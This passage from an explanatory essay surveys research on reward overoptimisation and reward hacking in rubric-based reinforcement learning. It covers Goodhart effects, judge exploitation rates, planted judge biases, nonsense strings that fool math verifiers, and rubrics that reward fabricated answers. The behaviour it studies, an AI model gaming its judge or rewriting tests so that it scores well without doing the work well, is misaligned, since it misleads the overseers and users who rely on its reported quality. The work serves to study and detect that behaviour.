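Average voice starts at 0.60 in both cases. In case A it falls to about 0.45, and in case B it rises to about 0.75. Both cases use the same judge, scores and training, and the judge does not score voice in either.

The covariance in case A is −0.1, so the approximation predicts a fall of 0.2, but the true fall is 0.15. With β at 5, the predicted and true falls are both 0.02. The approximation gives the right direction here but gets less accurate as the optimisation gets stronger.

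If readers care equally about voice and the judge's score, so that overall quality is the sum of the two, then case A raises average quality from 1.10 to 1.33, because the score rises by more than voice falls. An evaluation that reported only overall preference would show this improvement but not the decline in voice.

The size of the shift also depends on how common a quality is. For a quality that an output either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score between outputs with it and outputs without it, where $p$ is the share that have it. With β at 0.5, if a deadpan voice appears in 20% of stories and lowers the score by 0.1 points on average, its share falls to about 17%. If the voice appears in only 1% of stories and raises the score by 0.1 points, its share rises only to about 1.2%, so a small scoring advantage does little to make a rare quality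 more common.

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive a matching expression for a single step. They assume that an update changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage $A_{\text{pr}}$ under the proxy reward. The change in the true reward, which they call the expert reward, is then

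$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{exp}}\, A_{\text{pr}}]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Since advantages average zero for each prompt, this is a covariance too. The four stories above have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Putting voice in place of the expert's reward gives −0.2η in case A and +0.2η in case B.

The assumption is a big simplification, because a neural network doesn't store a separate probability for every story. An update that favours one story also favours others that resemble it, including some the judge never saw. In Ye and Benton's experiments, where a stronger model stood in for the expert, the expert's reward sometimes fell even while it was positively correlated with the proxy.

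### Why the correlation can change sign

At each training step, the effect on a quality the score leaves out depends on the covariance between that quality and the score among the policy's current outputs. Training changes those outputs, so it can also change the sign of the covariance.

Suppose there are three equally likely stories, and the judge rewards concrete detail. The first story has no such detail, with a score of 0 and a voice of 0.1. The second has a few well-chosen details, with a score of 1 and a voice of 0.9. The third is crammed with details, with a score of 2 and a voice of 0.4.

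| Penalty β | Average score | Average voice |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.98 | 0.41 |

At first, voice improves as detail increases, mainly because the empty story becomes rarer. Once it has almost disappeared, the stories that remain have either well-chosen details or too many, and those with too many score higher but have a worse voice. The judge's score rises throughout the table. A developer who tested the covariance between score and voice before training would have found it positive and wrongly concluded that optimising the score would not damage voice.

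One reason for a reversal like this is limited space. A 500-word story with wasted words can gain a vivid setting without losing anything, because the setting can replace those words. Once no words are wasted, raising the score further means replacing words that did something the judge doesn't reward. The same may happen with a limited number of reasoning tokens if the policy uses them to check its draft against the rubric.

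Reversals can also come from the judge. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law to reward models, using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of its four effects.

*Regressional* Goodhart is ordinary noise. Suppose the judge's score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Then the fraction of any gain in score that is real is

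$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the error has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Under these assumptions that fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise slows improvement but can't make quality fall.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the policy leaves the range in which the judge's score was a good guide. In Gao and colleagues' example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in those data. Gao and colleagues think this effect mainly caused the declines in their experiments. An example of *causal* Goodhart is when the judge rewards length because informative answers happen to be long, and the policy adds length without adding information.

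In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists judge manipulation and the rewriting of tests among the known patterns of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that any judge compresses many human values into one number, so outputs of very different quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. With AI feedback, they add, the policy's target also inherits the judging model's blind spots.

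The mathematics does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that reward hacking is the inevitable consequence of this compression. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, two outputs with equal scores keep the same relative probability they had before training, so leaving a quality out of the score does not by itself damage it. The damage occurs when high-scoring outputs are disproportionately poor in that quality, for example because a fabricated proof is easier for the policy to produce than a valid one with the same score.

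### When omitted attributes must suffer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective always leads to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up a limited resource. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective for as long as it can.

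If the process settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, put the freed resource into an attribute that the objective includes, and improve its objective, so the process would not have settled yet.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts attention towards these two, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The system then keeps shifting attention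 the same way, and if no value can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of about 14, which is lower than at the start.

The main theorem shows that, under a certain condition, fully optimising *any* incomplete objective leaves utility at or below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy this. The condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold.

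Several of these assumptions fit language models poorly. At the start of training, a policy rarely writes as well as it could, so it can often improve one quality without giving up another. A rubric has a maximum score, so the judge's scores stop changing the policy once every output in a group gets full marks, whereas the robot's objective always rewards further gains. The KL penalty and a fixed number of training steps also end optimisation early. The theorem is most useful as a warning about long optimisation at the limit of what a policy can write, where improving one quality does mean giving up another.

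Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify a case where an incomplete objective helps. If the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most to the person per unit of resource, and the robot wastes nothing, then any improvement in the objective close enough to the starting point also makes the person better off. A person can repeat these gains by continually revising the objective. But they have to know which attributes matter most at each step, which is difficult for qualities they can't name.

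### Paying teachers by test scores

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. In 1991, people in the United States were arguing about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics said that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to focus on the basic skills tested. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that shows when the critics are right.

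A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus $w$ for each point on the test. The teacher dislikes risk and chooses whatever effort is best for the teacher. If the best arrangement involves some effort on both, the employer should set

$$w = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2 (C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

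$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each kind of effort gets harder as the teacher does more of it, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. $C_{12}$ measures how effort on one task changes how hard it is to put more effort into the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the teacher's time and negative if working on one makes the other easier.

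If the test is perfectly accurate and $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1, the best reward is $1 - C_{12}$. This is 1 when the tasks are unrelated ($C_{12} = 0$), 0.5 when they compete ($C_{12} = 0.5$), and 1.5 when they help each other ($C_{12} = -0.5$). So even with perfect measurement, the employer should reward the measurable task less when it draws effort away from the other.

In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose job is worth nothing without unmeasured work, such as attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and can shift effort freely between measured and unmeasured work. Any reward for the measured work would draw all the effort there, so a fixed wage is better even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

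Whether tasks compete or help each other matters here in much the same way as the sign of the covariance does in training. The analogy is limited, though, because a policy has no salary and no dislike of effort. It does have a limited number of tokens per answer and a finite network, but nobody has shown that voice and structure compete for either in the way that two lessons compete for an afternoon. The contractor's willingness to do good work without a bonus roughly corresponds to the habits that a model learned from human writing before reinforcement learning began. A strong reward for something else can displace those habits even if nothing in the reward opposes them.

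### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, made the best-known measurement of how a proxy and the real goal diverge. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

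Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data (this $b$ has nothing to do with the penalty β). For best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, the curve was $d(a - bd)$. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score goes on rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, that is a distance of about 4.5.

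The best-of-n formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was chosen using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher peak gold scores. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, though the paper warns that this may depend on its settings.

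| Later work | What it adds | Stand-in for human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | The reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and its relatives | GPT-4 win rates |
| Aouad and colleagues | The best achievable gain grows very slowly with the amount of preference data | A reward model with 70 billion parameters |

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the rise and fall in quality in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao's formula fit the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so verbosity was not the only cause. Removing a fault that everyone can name may therefore leave in place others that affect hard-to-describe qualities.

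*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the early part of the curve. If the quality of the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at KL divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its judge. With $M$ comparisons to learn from, the best gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Because of the logarithm, more data helps only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

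Their experiments fit this well. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$, although $\log M$ explained almost as much, at 99.0%. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training any policies, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

These results support the general shape of the curve in several settings, but they provide limited evidence about tacit qualities because the gold standard was always another model that measured overall quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If a gold model can't recognise a good voice, the voice could get much worse or much better without changing the curve.

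### Lower averages and lost abilities

This theory doesn't imply that a quality must decline just because the rubric omits it. Case B is a counterexample, and there are less contrived reasons to expect no change at first. For example, researchers might define the tacit part of quality as what remains after the best linear prediction from the score. In the texts they used, the tacit part then has zero covariance with the score by construction, so the covariance rule predicts no initial drift. The covariance may be different in the policy's own stories than in the human-written ones, and it may change during training.

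Aouad and colleagues' argument for the largest possible gain applies equally to losses, so the KL divergence also limits how far an average can fall. If voice is normally distributed in the starting policy's stories, with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average can fall by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a divergence of $K$. The limit is two standard deviations at a divergence of 2 and four at a divergence of 8. A fall of four would make the average story's voice about as bad as the worst in 30,000 stories from the starting model. For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 6. The limit is therefore reassuring only for policies that have moved very little.

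A fall in the average doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. In case A, the story with the best voice drops from 25% of outputs to 6%. With β at 0.1, it would appear about once in 44,000 samples, and most users would reasonably conclude that the model could no longer write it. But reversing the reweighting would restore the original probabilities exactly. In a real network, reversing the training might not restore them, because the updates that make one kind of story rarer change weights that other kinds of writing also use.

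## What happens to overall quality when a model is trained on written rubrics?

Developers began training on rubrics because this worked better than asking a judge to score answers out of ten. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of about seven or eight criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

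In the simplest version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. A "pitfall" criterion, which the answer meets by avoiding a particular mistake, has a weight of 0.9.

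One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

In an invented pair of answers, Answer A recommends about 150 mEq and explains in one sentence that this is a partial correction, to avoid the complications of correcting too fast. Answer B works through the formula, cites the patient's weight and blood values, calls his condition severe, and recommends all 780 mEq.

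| Criterion | Weight | A | B, strict judge | B, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the arithmetic, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
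| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | **0.49** | **0.32** | **0.51** |

Two of the criteria have two parts, and B, the dangerous answer, meets only the first part of each. The safe answer wins if the judge gives no credit for meeting half a criterion, but B wins by a small margin if the judge gives full credit.

### How much rubrics helped

In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up weights. Compared with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

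Gunjal and colleagues also trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 conversations that they had held back.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

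A reference answer helped almost exactly as much as a rubric written without one, and the combination helped most. The rubric therefore adds something, but much of the gain comes from showing the judge what a good answer looks like. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers.

These are real gains, but HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini marked the answers in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems, but it only tests whether the model picks the right option. The results are good evidence that a rubric-trained model meets more written criteria, including criteria it never trained on, but they don't establish whether a reader would find its answers better overall.

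### Measuring how often the judge is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined whether better scores meant better answers. Gunjal is a co-author, and both papers come from Scale AI, which supplies training data. The team trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge, keeping everything else the same.

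The judges were checked against a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that had no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

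$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

For example, if the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, didn't help. Their rate in medicine under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

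The rate's level is harder to interpret than its rise, because a judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. The rate will also rise when real improvements run out, because mistakes then make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. But the reward curves support the idea that something went wrong. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

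HealthBench, graded by another model, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge still improved on the original model by this measure, and the damage came from training for too long. Gao and colleagues found this same rise and fall with reward models.

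Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

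### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which is computed from the policy alone.

First, the policy gets the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers to a prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

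$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}})$$

If $\ell$ is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training. A developer could not have told from the weak judge's own score when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when relying on the training judge.

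When the original medical model could read the rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge reached without the rubric. About half of the rubric's weight is for stating particular facts, and the criteria usually contain those facts, so the score is less impressive than it looks.

A more serious weakness is that the signal can't detect harm to a quality the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards the answers that the policy writes with the rubric in view. Under the strong judges, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer following the signal would have kept training.

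### Better scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then took the final model from the medical run that used the strong judge and compared it to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel first chose between each pair of answers using the rubric, then chose again without it.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it was not. The same three models judged both times, so the reversal comes from the change in instructions.

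The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges rated the trained model higher on completeness but lower overall. Training with a stronger judge made the drop in overall quality smaller but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, which had the smallest drop, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the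 original model's.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a policy can score better on a well-applied rubric while becoming worse overall. However, the "rubric-free" judges did have written criteria. Their instructions defined five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and emphasized factual errors. They also specified that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it also matches the trained model's faults almost exactly. Judges without this guidance might have preferred the original model by a smaller margin, or not at all.

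The size of the loss also depends on the questions. On HealthBench conversations, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall, and they preferred the original in 57% of the cases that had a clear winner on both methods. The smaller loss is more likely due to the conversations themselves than to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues connect to the smaller effects. Those rubrics can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the judges never saw them and the policy never trained on them. The trained model's answers also grew less on these conversations, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8 on the original medical prompts.

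### Rewarding what is there

A well-applied rubric may make answers worse because it mostly rewards what an answer includes, and gives little weight to what it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% concerns errors or things the answer should avoid.

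This imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way in which an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, and it loses little if the material is unnecessary.

The trained model behaved as this explanation predicts. It satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while the figure for criteria about errors and omissions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

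Conciseness, like voice, falls under case A of the covariance rule, because longer answers meet more presence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by comparing answers to the same prompt at different points in training, which controls for prompt difficulty. The share of presence criteria that an answer met correlated with its length (0.53), its number of factual claims (0.44) and its number of false claims (0.20).

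Its correlation with the *proportion* of claims that were false was −0.01, essentially zero. This matters for the fall in factual correctness because the rating scale counts errors. An answer with one or two errors gets about 5, and one with three or four gets about 3. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 28 has about three, so the longer answer gets a lower rating even though the same proportion of its claims is false. The lower rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at telling true from false, though a patient might still be worse off with three false statements than with one.

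All of this evidence is correlational. Length, presence criteria and false claims all increased during the same training, but something else could have driven all three, such as a judge that favours long answers whatever the criteria are. Training again with more weight on errors and padding would test this directly by showing whether the answers stay short. Mahmoud and colleagues leave that test, along with rubrics that change during training, to later work.

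Adding pitfall criteria may not be a simple fix. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because writing good ones requires predicting the mistakes a policy will make. But HealthBench also mostly rewards what a response includes, so their test might have missed a benefit.

### How good is the reference panel?

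The panel consists of language models, so it may share blind spots with the judges it checks. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
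| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The panel members agreed more closely with the experts than the weak judge did, which supports the results about weak judges. But they agreed no more closely than the strong judge did, so when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge credited, it isn't clear which a human expert would agree with. The strong judge's exploitation rate of 15–28% may therefore partly reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good graders.

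The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, one criterion at a time. They didn't compare the trained policy's answers with the original's, so no human checked the central reversal. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so another run with different random samples could have a different peak or a smaller loss, although the four main runs and two larger models all showed changes in the same direction.

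### Planting a flaw in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. They used an ordinary rubric score plus a 0.5 bonus whenever an answer showed a chosen quirk. The four quirks were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model, on instruction-following and healthcare prompts, giving eight combinations of quirk and prompt type.

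The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. It started as early as step 68, for blessings in healthcare answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. The quirks it exploited early tended to be those that already appeared in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the quirk is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

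| Prompts | Quirk | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Healthcare | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Healthcare | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

This is what the covariance rule would predict, since the lower rubric score counts against the bonus when a quirk accompanies bad answers. Six runs are too few to be sure of the relationship, and the table omits the two combinations without exploitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those quirks in the first place.

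Training on healthcare prompts without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, fell little or not at all for several of the affected models. The researchers suggest that the model that grades Arena-Hard may reward the same behaviors.

They also built an agent to identify when exploitation began using only the training logs, without access to the separate bonus. Across the six runs, its best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Monitors that checked each step in isolation detected nothing in three of the six runs. Detecting a gradual change in style seems to require comparing early answers with late ones.

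### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge's flaws matter only if the policy produces outputs that trigger them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training whether this would happen. They used judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference and sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

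A pattern's *exposure* is the number of undeserved rewards to expect from it per training step. It equals the number of answers in the step, multiplied by how often the starting policy produces the pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A developer can measure both rates in advance. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7.

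Across 36 training runs with seven judges, the policy exploited a pattern in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it the one the judge accepted most often. Another six runs used two patterns chosen so that exposure and one of its two components ranked them differently, and the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure every time. Exposure doesn't predict what happens later, when a pattern that the judge accepts more readily can replace the first.

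A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. In all three runs on hard problems, the policy exploited a judge that scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, while it exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, because GRPO gives each accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, that advantage is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and about 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, a trick that works may be the only rewarded answer in the group.

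The main weakness is that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced these patterns by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 initial answers contained one, so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to produce them. They also studied short nonsense strings and mathematical answers, not essays and rubrics. Padding and disclaimers are far more common in ordinary writing than a lone bracket, so exposure might matter even more there, but nobody has tested that.

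### Rubrics that reward an impossible answer

The rubric itself can also be flawed, especially when a model writes it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out.

One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no prevention trials. A rubric written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the theory that no trials means no effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

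For each task, a model wrote a rubric, a strong attacking model read it and wrote an answer meant to exploit it, and a judge scored that answer and an honest one. The rubric failed if the attacking answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated the task's list of permitted and prohibited claims. Rubrics from eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time on 150 tasks, and between 36% and 98% of the time on 45 tasks selected for difficulty.

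Rubrics that followed the lists of permitted claims never failed on those 45 tasks. This shows that the missing criteria could be put into words, though the test is partly circular because the final check used the same lists. Asking the models to reward faithful use of evidence reduced failures on the hard tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

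The exact failure rates are unreliable. When Qin and colleagues kept the same rubrics, answers and scores but changed the model that checked for prohibited claims, the failure rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. They also didn't train a policy. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training receives only the rewards and has to find the weakness by trial and error.

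### Are these losses tacit?

Most of the losses in these experiments involve things that someone had written down or could have. When a judge accepts half of a two-part criterion, the rubric already states the whole criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics didn't cover false claims, padding and irrelevant material well, but the instructions to their rubric-free judges described each in a sentence or two. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, a person who understood the evidence could have written the missing criterion.

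Conciseness is harder to classify. The judges' instructions define the best answers as those where "every sentence earns its place". That standard is easy to write but hard to apply, because deciding what belongs in a reply to a worried patient takes a sense of what matters to that patient. Spangher and colleagues found a similar problem with voice in fiction, which their criteria named but the judge's marks captured poorly. The fall of 2.91 points is so large that much of it probably comes from padding, which a word limit could have reduced. Choosing what to leave out could be a tacit skill, but the ratings don't separate poor choices of this kind from padding.

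The closest thing to a test of literary quality comes from the planted-bias experiments, in which Wang and colleagues ran their models on WritingBench, an automated benchmark for writing. The original model scored 4.5. After training without a planted bias, it scored 4.4 when trained on instruction-following prompts and 4.1 when trained on healthcare prompts. With a planted bias that the policy exploited, scores ranged from 3.3 to 4.0. So rubric training on medical questions may have made the model a slightly worse writer even without a planted bias. But the drop is small and comes from a single small model, and WritingBench also scores writing against written criteria, so it could entirely miss a loss of voice.

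## Does a judge that gives an overall verdict avoid the problem?

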